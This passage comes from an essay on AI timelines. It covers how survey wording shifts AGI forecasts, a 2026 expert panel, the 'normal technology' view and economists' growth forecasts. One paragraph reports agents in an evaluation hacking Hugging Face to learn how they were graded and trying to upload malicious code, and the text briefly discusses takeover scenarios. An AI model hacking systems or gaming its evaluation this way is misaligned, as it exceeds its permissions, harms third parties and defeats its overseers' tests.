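Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, but they suggest several. Before answering the question about occupations, people had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automatable, and then name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about a surgeon's day may make automation look harder. Some people may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Others may have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instruction. Only the people asked about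 tasks were told to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt science.

A smaller change in wording also has a large effect. Half the researchers gave the year by which they saw a fixed probability, such as 50%, of high-level machine intelligence. The other half gave the probability of it within a fixed number of years, such as 20. Logically, both formats describe the same belief, but the researchers who gave years put a 50% chance 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. The published 2047 weights the two halves equally, so it falls between their separate answers of about 2040 and 2057, and nobody knows which wording produces the more accurate forecast.

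Effects of this size suggest that many researchers had no settled date in mind and worked one out when they saw the question. Most of the researchers know how the technology works, but in 2023 only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

Comparisons between rounds are more trustworthy than any single date because the questions stayed nearly the same. In 2023, even the wording that produced the longer wait gave 34 years, less than the 37 years from the two wordings combined in 2022. Expectations had therefore moved earlier, even though the dates depend heavily on the wording.

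### Who answers

People who think a question is foolish tend not to answer it. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and lifelong critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". They then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. Those answers were no evidence that the majority who had not replied expected later dates, but three are too few to show much.

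The people who did reply were an unusual group. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) objects that only 29 of the 170 were among the most cited researchers in AI, while 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence, a field whose members are trying to build it. Müller and Bostrom published separate results for each group, with a median of 2040 for the conference participants and 2050 for the most cited researchers. Ten years is a real difference, though smaller than the effect of swapping "tasks" for "occupations".

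AI Impacts tried harder to avoid the problem. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers individually, offered to pay them for taking part and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", but only 15% replied in 2023. AI Impacts found that people who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to respond, and that those who did respond expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. A sample balanced in this respect would therefore have given a slightly earlier date.

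People who volunteer for surveys out of interest in AI give quite different answers. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030 in the previous year's open forecasting survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the participants as junior, with fairly short timelines. Their forecasts of 2025 benchmark scores were about right, so they were not simply carried away by enthusiasm, but they do not represent the field.

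Superforecasters are an alternative to AI researchers as a source of forecasts, since they have a record of predicting other things correctly. Hadshar describes a four-month tournament in 2022 for which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The superforecasters put the chance of AGI at 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. The experts put it at 3%, 45.5% and 85% for the same dates.

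A reply in the discussion of *The case for AGI by 2030* discounts the superforecasters' numbers because they date from before ChatGPT, because the superforecasters' predictions of computing power were very wrong, and because they had earned their reputation by forecasting near-term political events. By 2026, superforecasters had moved a long way towards the experts' view.

### The panel of spring 2026

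The best recent evidence comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked the panel about AGI under its strict definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI existed. If that happens, the experts' median forecasts were a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047 on the same condition. Together, these figures imply that superforecasters saw a chance of more than 40% by 2050, about double what they gave in 2022, though the two definitions of AGI may not match.

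The institute also repeated a question from summer 2025 about how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8 (like electricity or the internet), 24% to level 9 (like agriculture) and 11% to level 10, a new epoch. Superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. In 2025 the superforecasters most often chose level 7, the same level as credit cards, and in 2026 they most often chose level 8. But of everyone who answered twice, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

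All these answers predate the autumn of 2026. In their first report on the panel, Murphy and colleagues recorded that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI did so about a year later. One of the spring forecasts was also nearly met before the survey closed. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would have a time horizon of 3.4 hours at an 80% success rate. On 8 May METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. A new survey would probably give earlier dates, but nobody knows how much earlier.

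Another problem with the wording is that the question is about what the panel will later agree on. The blogger titotal examined an earlier question of this type in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, describe AI progress since 2025 as "rapid". It then reported the average answer, 23%, as though it were the chance of rapid progress, and corrected the text after titotal and another critic complained.

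titotal's example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose an expert believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects the panel to recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, and to see it where there is none 20% of the time. The chance that the panel will call progress rapid is then 23% × 90% plus 77% × 20%, or about 36%. An expert who follows the instructions will answer 36%, although she believes 23%.

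The institute has a reasonable defence, which is that a forecast of "rapid progress" can be scored only if somebody rules on whether it happened, and a large panel is a better judge of that than any one member. titotal accepts this but would also ask people directly what they believe.

The AGI question of 2026 is clearer, because experts estimate the probability that a majority of the panel will agree, rather than a share of votes. The same arithmetic applies, but in the other direction. If an expert expects the panel to be wrong one time in ten, whether or not AGI exists, an answer of 80% means the expert thinks there is an 87.5% chance that AGI will exist. The dates may be off as well. The definition covers every occupation, so panellists could argue for years over the last few and agree well after most people would say AGI had arrived.

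### The chance of living to see it

The panel's 2050 applies only if AGI comes before 2100, so the probability for each date has to be multiplied by 80%:

- by 2039: 80% × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 80% × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 80% × 75% = 60%
- by 2100: 80%

The chance reaches 50% in about 2058, eight years later than the headline date. People now in their late forties can expect, on average, to live until roughly then.

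The table below shows the chance that AGI will exist by the year in which a person of each age can expect to die, based on the 2026 life tables and straight lines drawn between the panel's dates. The fourth column gives the chance that AGI will have existed for at least ten years by then, in case society takes that long to change. The last column gives the chance of full automation of labour by then, based on a straight line between the 2023 survey's dates, from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116.

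| Age in 2026 | Average date of death | AGI exists | AGI has existed for ten years | Full automation of labour is possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2041 | 24% | 8% | 12% |
| 30 | 2074 | 65% | 59% | 29% |
| 0 | 2100 | 80% | 74% | 42% |

Half the people alive are younger than about 31, so the middle row is close to the figure for a typical living person. A ten-year delay barely changes a newborn's chance but cuts the 70-year-old's by two-thirds. For older people, the speed of adoption matters almost as much as the date of invention.

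The calculation is crude. It assumes that everyone of a given age will die on the same average date, though some 70-year-olds will die this year and others will reach 100. This makes the newborn's figure somewhat too high, because a child who dies at ten misses most of the chance, while one who lives to 100 gains only a little. Death rates will probably keep falling, which would raise all the figures. The averages are for the whole world, but a 30-year-old in Japan can expect to live longer than one in Nigeria. Multiplying one group median by another is also only an approximation, because the expert who gave the median answer to the first question may not have done so on the second.

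The Richter question is a closer measure of civilisational disruption than the AGI question. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI would reach level 9 or 10 by 2040, but only about a 22% chance of AGI by then. Part of the difference may be statistical, because the Richter figures are averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the AGI figures are medians. But the panel may also think that AI could transform society before it can do every desk job. On the Richter figures, a 70-year-old has about one chance in three of living to see disruption on that scale.

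Ord's median forecast for the arrival of transformative AI is 2038, which would give a 70-year-old slightly better than even odds of living to see it. His date is earlier than the panel's because he expects faster progress than the median panellist did, not because his definition is easier to meet. His threshold is in some ways harder to reach, since it includes a doubling in the pace of science.

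If the milestone is full automation of labour, a newborn's chance of living to see it falls below one half and a 30-year-old's below one third. Much of that fall may come from how the question is worded rather than from beliefs about the world. The same survey's dates for high-level machine intelligence, 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, would give the 70-year-old a chance of about 38%. Asking about occupations instead of tasks reduces it to 12%.

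## The view that change will be gradual

Some researchers expect AI to take several decades to transform society. They accept that AI is improving quickly and that its effects will eventually be very large, but they think companies, professions and laws will change far more slowly than the technology.

The best-known statement of this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" because they expect it to affect society much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They don't mean that it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

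### Why better AI might change little at first

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model, and innovation turns it into products. In early adoption, people decide to use a product and learn how. In adaptation, the last stage, organisations, professions and laws change to make good use of the technology. This often requires many people to agree, so it can take decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the costs of failing to modernise are obvious.

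They also think AI often speeds up the wrong part of a job. Earlier software has already sped up much of what was easy to speed up, so the parts that are still slow are usually slow for other reasons. Their clearest example is drug development, where clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. If finding a promising drug takes four years and testing it takes twelve, an AI that finds the drug in a day would be useful but not revolutionary, because the drug would still take about twelve years to reach patients instead of sixteen.

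Unreliability also holds back the adoption of AI. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote given in July at a leading machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) explains why a single accuracy score can fail to show how reliable an AI agent is. An agent that scores 70% might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, and a company could safely hand it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten on any task, so somebody would have to check everything it does. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over about two years, and found that accuracy had risen dramatically but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

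Many statistics about rapid adoption actually measure how many people have access to a product. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that it apparently had only 200 million a year later. Nearly a year after OpenAI first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. These figures date from 2025 and will have changed a great deal since, but reorganising a hospital around a chatbot is still much harder than signing up for one.

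On this view, a new model's success or failure to impress is not evidence about whether change will be gradual. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point when the launch of GPT-5 disappointed people and interest in their essay rose. Evidence has to come from the later stages, in what happens to productivity, jobs and institutions. Supporters therefore don't need to revise the view with each week's news, but strong evidence against it might arrive late.

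### What Narayanan and Kapoor now concede

In 2025 they thought AI researchers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and barely discussed it. They admitted in a footnote that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if somebody achieved it.

By July 2026, recursive self-improvement took up a large part of Narayanan's keynote. He said companies could achieve it in the laboratory, and he worked through what would follow if one did so within a year. He defended the normal-technology framework "unless and until" something like this makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. But he argued that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

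Narayanan's reason is that people confuse four separate achievements: AI that improves itself, AI with humanlike abilities, AI that can transform the economy, and superintelligence. None of them guarantees any of the others. He agrees that AGI has already arrived in one sense, because current models could transform the economy if people connected them to existing systems, gave them the unwritten knowledge of each profession, made them reliable and amended the regulations that keep them out. He expects this work to take a couple of decades, even if the models never improve again.

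Narayanan also said in July that language models seemed nowhere near the great creative leaps of human science, and he illustrated the gap with a remark by Dwarkesh Patel. He called his explanations hypotheses. The mathematical results that changed Patel's mind came that autumn and weakened this part of the keynote. The argument about clinical trials and regulations does not depend on it.

Their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), appeared on 10 November 2026, the day the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts to 2027. It announced a non-profit organisation to study what limits AI's effects on society. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, and the first question on their research agenda is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still think that human and organisational change will limit the pace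 of social change more than AI's abilities will. They also doubt, as before, that AI can do open-ended research, because expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote in their first tests.

Their position has changed most on how much institutions should do. They now call for "dramatic institutional change" and criticise people who point out a bottleneck and stop there. If clinical trials are slowing new medicines, they want to know whether testing can become faster.

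It is not entirely clear whether they predict civilisational disruption. Electricity is a level 8 on Nate Silver's scale, just below the threshold for such disruption. But in his keynote, Narayanan described AI as transformative on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, which would meet the threshold. If he means that literally, he and Kokotajlo both expect civilisation to become very different but disagree about whether that will take a few years or a few decades.

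### How long electricity took

People who expect gradual change often cite the electrification of factories. Inventors had built practical dynamos, which generate electric power, by the 1870s. DeLong notes in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology* that factories then took nearly half a century to reorganise to take full advantage of dynamos.

A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which drove the machines through a system of shafts and belts. Managers had to put some machines close to the engine, even if materials then took a roundabout route through the building. According to the History News Network account, the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with an electric one. They kept everything else, and productivity barely improved.

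The gains came when owners gave each machine its own small motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a central engine, so owners could arrange them on a single floor in the order of the production steps. Workers could start and stop their own machines, so they made more decisions and therefore needed more training and different contracts. An owner who wanted the full benefit of electricity had to change the building, the equipment, the flow of work and the terms of employment.

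Few owners hurried to do this. *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* quotes the economic historian Paul David, who explained that the old factories still worked, so replacing them did not pay. Electric lighting and motors each passed the halfway mark and began to affect productivity growth only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first public power stations opened and about twenty years after factories began to buy motors in large numbers.

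Even forty years is well within a lifetime. A child who was ten when the first power stations opened was about fifty when the gains arrived. If AI follows the same course, a twenty-year lag starting with ChatGPT's release in late 2022 would end in 2042, and a forty-year lag in 2062. At today's death rates, more than four in five people now alive would still be living in 2042, and about three in five in 2062. The average 70-year-old would die shortly before 2042, while people now in their mid-forties can expect to live until about 2062.

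### What economists expect

The most detailed forecasts of AI's economic effects come from Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the American public. In every group, the median forecast for growth of the American economy was 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% over the medium term and 1.7% over the long term, so the groups expected AI to raise growth but not to transform the economy.

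Karger and colleagues also asked people to suppose that AI would progress at a particular speed up to 2030. In their "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outdoes every freelance software engineer, paralegal and customer service agent, and it completes research that used to take years in days or months. Robots can help in any home or factory in the world. An ability counts only if the AI is as cheap and reliable as a person is today.

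Even then, the experts forecast growth of only about 4% a year, and the economists alone forecast 3.5%. The table shows what such rates would mean if each lasted from 2026 to 2050. In a model by the economist Anton Korinek, productivity can grow by more than 18% a year after AGI, and the last row applies that rate to the whole economy.

| Forecast | Growth per year | Time for the economy to double | Size in 2050 compared with 2026 |
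|---|---|---|---|
| Typical long-term baseline | 1.7% | 41 years | 1.5 times |
| Median of each group | 2.5% | 28 years | 1.8 times |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | About 4% | 18 years | 2.6 times |
| Korinek's model | 18% | 4 years | 53 times |

About 62% of American adults now have a job or are looking for one. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected this share to fall to 55% by 2050. They attributed roughly half of the fall to AI, equivalent to about 10 million lost jobs. Most of the rest would happen anyway as the population ages. They also expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth. These changes would be large, but they would not amount to civilisational disruption, and Karger and colleagues point out that each has a precedent. The American economy grew about as fast after the Second World War, and the share of adults in the labour force was about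 as low before large numbers of women took paid jobs.

The economists gave these figures even though, on average, they saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Their reasons for expecting modest effects included slow adoption, an ageing population, shortages of infrastructure and the history of earlier technologies. The survey instructions also reminded them that the scenarios described what AI could do, and that regulation or difficulty installing it could delay its use.

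Karger and colleagues found that experts' disagreements about the long-term economy came more from differing views on what very capable AI would do to it than from differing views on how fast AI would improve. Two economists could therefore agree on the year AGI will arrive and still disagree about whether it will change people's lives much.

The forecasts for the rapid scenario deserve less confidence than the others. The economists' answers varied much more for that scenario, as one would expect when nobody has seen anything like it. Forecasters who look for the closest match in history will almost always predict something that has happened before.

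### Why some models predict explosive growth

Some economic models predict growth many times faster than anything in the past. They differ from other models mainly in how much human work they assume AI can replace, especially whether it can replace all of it.

In a simple textbook model where workers earn two-thirds of all income, doubling the number of machines without adding workers raises output by only about 26%. Each new machine adds less than the one before, because there are fewer workers per machine. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output. If machines can do everything that workers do, building more machines also adds workers, and output can grow as fast as the machines multiply.

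Growth becomes explosive if the machines also do research. A larger economy can then run more AI researchers, which improve the technology and make the economy grow faster still. If the economy takes ten years to double and each later doubling takes a fifth less time than the one before, the next doublings take 8 years, 6.4 years and 5.1 years. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 50 years, so output would become infinite by then. Some limit, such as energy, land or raw materials, must stop the process first. But growth in a model like this can become extraordinary long before it reaches the limit.

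If even one essential task still needs a person, that task limits how much AI can raise output. Imagine a product that takes ten steps of one hour each. If AI does nine of them instantly, a worker can make ten products in the time one used to take, but no more than that, however good AI becomes at those nine steps. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* makes this argument about the whole economy. Healthcare, education and construction have become relatively more expensive because they are hard to make more efficient, and they have held back growth. Research also has steps that limit output in this way.

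Economists' growth estimates depend heavily on what they assume AI will be able to do. Daron Acemoglu, who thinks AI will do only a few valuable tasks well in the near future, estimates that it will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate a gain of 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, but expect it to fade unless AI also automates the production of ideas. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued in 2024 that if AI could replace human labour broadly, the chance of explosive growth by 2100 would be roughly even. They also listed many things that could prevent it, including regulation and physical limits.

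*Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) compares the possible effects of generative AI to those of three inventions. The light bulb permanently raised output per hour, but growth returned to normal once everybody had one. The dynamo led to a long series of further inventions, and the microscope helped scientists make discoveries. Explosive-growth models assume that AI can both help scientists make discoveries and do the scientists' job itself.

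The survey's rapid scenario describes AI that outperforms people at *most* tasks, which may help explain why the economists forecast growth far below explosive rates. They could reasonably assume that the remaining tasks would hold growth back. If AI could do every task, that constraint would disappear, although slow adoption and physical limits would remain.

### What AI has done to jobs so far

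Early evidence on jobs is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to other groups after generative AI came into wide use. Older workers were much less affected. This would be expected if companies were using AI for work they used to give to beginners.

But Karger and colleagues' review notes that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers in Denmark, and that it had little to do with whether a worker's employer had adopted AI. Something else, such as weaker demand, may have caused much of it. A 2026 study by Davis found that since late 2022 employment had grown more slowly in the American sectors most exposed to AI than in others, but wages there had not fallen. The overall mix of occupations has stayed fairly stable. AI may already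 be hurting some young workers, but its effect on the economy as a whole is not yet clear.

Software is the best place to look for AI's early effects, because programmers adopted it faster than almost anyone. Narayanan divides their work into deciding what to build, writing and debugging the code, and delivering a product that works for customers. AI speeds up the writing and debugging, which made up perhaps a third of the work before AI.

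This explains how a company can write far more code without releasing far more software. A project might take nine weeks, with three for each part. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the coding takes about two days and the whole project takes 6.3 weeks, so the team finishes 43% more projects in the same time. If coding took no time at all, the team would finish only 50% more. Narayanan thinks the actual gain may be smaller because the other two parts are growing. More code means more to test, understand and maintain, and somebody has to be accountable for it.

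He adds that demand for work can grow when it becomes cheaper. Ten years ago the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would more or less disappear within five years, but they have adopted AI enthusiastically and there are now more of them. Translation software was close to human quality nearly a decade ago, yet the number of human translators has stayed roughly stable. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at companies that blamed AI for layoffs, and found that all of them were under financial pressure and had other reasons to cut costs.

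These examples are good evidence that a machine can excel at a job's central task without replacing the people who do the job. They are weaker evidence about AI that could do the whole job, because a hospital that reads more scans needs more radiologists only while some of the work still requires one.

The historian Lee Vinsel told a meeting of fellow historians in November 2026 that people were taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable" (Vinsel 2026, *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*). The essay *AI is not normal technology*, though critical of the gradual view, accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether work will be unrecognisable by 2035. It objects that AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, whatever happens to employment.

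### Whether AI could speed up its own adoption

AI might help to install AI, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, whereas a dynamo could not redesign a factory. An AI agent could connect a hospital's old record systems, write down how an experienced clerk handles unusual cases, and train the staff. It could help with reliability, integration and unwritten knowledge, which are all on Narayanan's list of barriers. It could also draft a new regulation, but a legislature would still have to pass it.

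The cost of replacing old equipment may also matter less. Factory owners waited because they had paid for buildings that still worked. A company that sells advice, software or bookkeeping has much less to replace, and a new competitor can organise itself around AI from the start. Such competition will be slower in medicine, law and government, where newcomers need a licence or cannot enter at all.

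Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. A new model can reach hundreds of millions of people the day it is ready, whereas households had to wait years for computers and internet connections to become affordable. They think this has made the whole process only slightly faster, because people still have to learn new habits and organisations have to change.

*Lab vs. Life*, a critique of the original essay, questions another step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. They expect AI developers to need feedback from real use, so each round of progress would have to wait until people had widely adopted the previous one. The critique suggests that AI trained intensively on tasks such as coding might acquire skills that carry over to other work, without much feedback from customers. Adoption could then still be slow without holding back the technology, and each year's new users would start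 with a much more capable system than the previous year's users did.

Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up its own adoption. A good test would be to compare how long similar companies take to reorganise their work around each new generation of models. If the time keeps falling, electrification will look like a poor precedent for AI.

### Disruptions that need few users

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. That is broadly true of job losses, but much less true of some other disruptions. The most serious objection to the gradual view is that some disasters do not depend on AI being widely adopted.

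| Disruption | Who must be using capable AI | What slow adoption does |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment | Most employers | Delays it |
| Very rapid economic growth | Much of the economy | Delays it |
| Large cyberattack | One group of attackers | May make it worse |
| Engineered pandemic | One group with a laboratory | Does little to prevent it |
| Seizure of power | A faction in a government, an army or an AI company | May make it harder |
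| Loss of control | The developer | Does little to prevent it |

Slow adoption may increase the damage from a cyberattack. An attacker needs one capable AI and an internet connection, while defenders have to find and repair weaknesses in thousands of hospitals, banks and water companies, many of which run old systems. The obstacles that have kept air traffic control on mid-century technology would also delay those repairs.

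A similar imbalance exists in biology. The clinical trials that slow down new medicines do not slow down somebody who wants to spread a disease. Making a pathogen would still be hard, because it requires materials, equipment and practical skill, but these obstacles will stop far fewer people if AI can supply the expertise. An attacker also does not have to wait for the rest of the economy to adopt AI.

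The gradual view is more convincing about seizures of power. A faction that wants to rule a country needs officials to carry out its orders and soldiers or police to enforce them. If AI has not yet taken over those jobs, the people doing them can refuse. A small group could use AI to plan a coup or disable communications, but staying in control would be harder while the state depended on human cooperation.

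The users who matter most for loss of control are the AI company's own staff, who adopt new models first. In Paul Christiano's takeover scenario, the AI agents start inside the company that built them. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. They also predict that AI will not be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are right, a takeover by manipulation would be difficult, but a takeover by hacking would require neither skill.

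Events in 2026 showed that AI can cause harm outside a company before any customer uses it. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes how hundreds of OpenAI agents got access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how the evaluation was grading them. Other agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code to it. The claim that risks arise only at deployment would still hold if running an agent in a test counted as deployment, but deployment of that kind takes minutes, so it offers none of the delay that makes the gradual view reassuring.

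Kapoor and Narayanan take these incidents seriously and devoted more than 13,000 words to them. They propose resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents instead of relying only on well-behaved AI. This would help against most of the dangers in the table, whoever or whatever caused them. But hospitals, utilities and governments would have to do much of the work, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect these institutions to change slowly.

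## The view that such predictions deserve little trust

Kokotajlo, Ord and Narayanan disagree about when AI will transform society, but all three expect it to. Some people think none of them has good enough grounds for his prediction. Since the 1950s, experts have been predicting thinking machines within a generation. The early deadlines all passed, and the experts had an interest in choosing dates they would live to see.

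In *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky has some sympathy for people who distrust these predictions, because he has felt the same way. The idea sounds too wild to them, and believing that one lives at the turning point of history looks like self-delusion. The people who discuss these forecasts are also few, alike and insular. Such sceptics don't need to propose a different date, and will wait until hundreds or thousands of experts have criticised one another's work and reached a consensus like the one on climate change.

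### What the early forecasters wrote

The most quoted prediction is from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates the sentence to 1965, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their sources for the funder Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. The deadline was therefore 1980 or 1985, and no machine came close by either date.

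The rest of Simon's passage is less extreme. He distinguished what machines could do from what employers would use them for, and he expected people to keep the jobs where their advantage was greatest, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. One of his earlier predictions is easier to judge. In 1957 he expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.

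The British mathematician I. J. Good kept changing his predicted date. In 1959 he guessed 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between 1972 and 1989. Good (1962) thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only slightly more than that. The machine could design a better machine, and science would advance explosively. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

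In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good thought it "more probable than not" that before the century ended somebody would build a machine far better than any person at every intellectual activity. By 1970 he expected it in about 1994, give or take ten years. One miss would be weak evidence against a forecast made at better than even odds, but Good made four forecasts in eleven years and all of them were too early. He also gave an early version of the argument from recursive self-improvement, on which the shortest forecasts still depend.

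Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was 33 when he said in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". In 1967 he wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. He died in 2016 without seeing machines surpass people in general intelligence, and the youngest adults of 1961 are now in their eighties.

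A more famous quotation comes from Darrach's (1970) *Life* magazine article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, in which Minsky expects a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Many of Minsky's colleagues thought this a little wishful and asked for 15 years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to doubt the article. One of the robot's creators said that Darrach had invented quotations and described demonstrations he never saw. The article also calls Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspells the robot's name, which was Shakey. Minsky later claimed to have shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy, who estimated that it would take between four and four hundred years, but Muehlhauser found no record of McCarthy saying anything like that before 1977. The 1967 quotation is more reliable evidence, and the prediction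 in it was also wrong.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, is the only one of the four who may still be right. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He relied mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and said he could be wrong if that improvement stopped in the early 2000s because nobody could automate hardware design. His deadline of 2030 is four years away, and the AI Futures Project's current dates fall before it.

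### How typical these predictions were

People remember the boldest forecasts. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no date for human-level machines, and he suspects that researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

The only survey from the period supports him, because most of the specialists asked did not make Simon's mistake. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. About 27% expected it within 20 years, and 42% thought it would take more than 50. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* puts the median at 50 years, which would be 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The exact figure means little, though, because Michie seems to have offered no choices between 20 and 50 years.

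Experts also have not promised human-level AI continuously since then. According to Muehlhauser, the enthusiasm peaked between 1956 and 1973, and after that few experts discussed human-level AI as something to expect soon. The boom of the early 1980s was about "expert systems", programs that copied a specialist's decisions in one narrow field. A search for dated forecasts of human-level AI found only three published between 1971 and 1992.

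Some of the early doubters had better reasons than the optimists. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a simple job. This fairly describes the neural networks behind today's AI. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, but in 1970 Darrach reported one that beat some gifted amateurs. Muehlhauser, who read Dreyfus's whole report, still judged it largely correct about the methods of the time. Shannon and Dreyfus were right that those methods would fail, but that did not mean all methods would.

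### Whether people choose dates within their own lifetimes

The accusation about motives is known as the Maes-Garreau law, the claim that people expect exciting technologies to arrive just before they themselves are likely to die.

Pattie Maes, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, noticed the pattern among colleagues who hoped to escape death by copying their minds into computers. For a talk in 1993, she collected public predictions of when this would be possible and compared each date with the year the predictor would turn seventy. Her colleague Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, recalled that the two years matched for every predictor.

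Maes did not keep the data. The law comes from *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a 2007 post on The Technium by Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine, who named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. Kelly made his own chart, in which half the predictors expected superhuman AI before they died, assuming they all lived to 100. This is much weaker than Maes's result, since the other half did not expect to see it even with such long lives. Kelly also suggests an innocent explanation for the pattern, that people find it hard to picture the world after their deaths and so expect whatever they can picture to happen before then.

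It is easy to find people who predict dates they could just live to see. Scientific American's *In the Year 9595* describes a 2011 conference at which hundreds of enthusiasts discussed progress towards 2045, the year the inventor Ray Kurzweil had set for vastly superhuman computers and human immortality. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 that year. But sceptics also use their own lifetimes as a measure. When Brooks published dated technology forecasts, he included "Not In My Lifetime" as a possible answer and stopped at 2050, when he will be 95.

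*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) tested the law on a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor had given a range. The predictor's date of death could be estimated for 55 of them. Only 12 of the 55 predictions, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death. As a rough comparison, about 9 would have done so if the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after.

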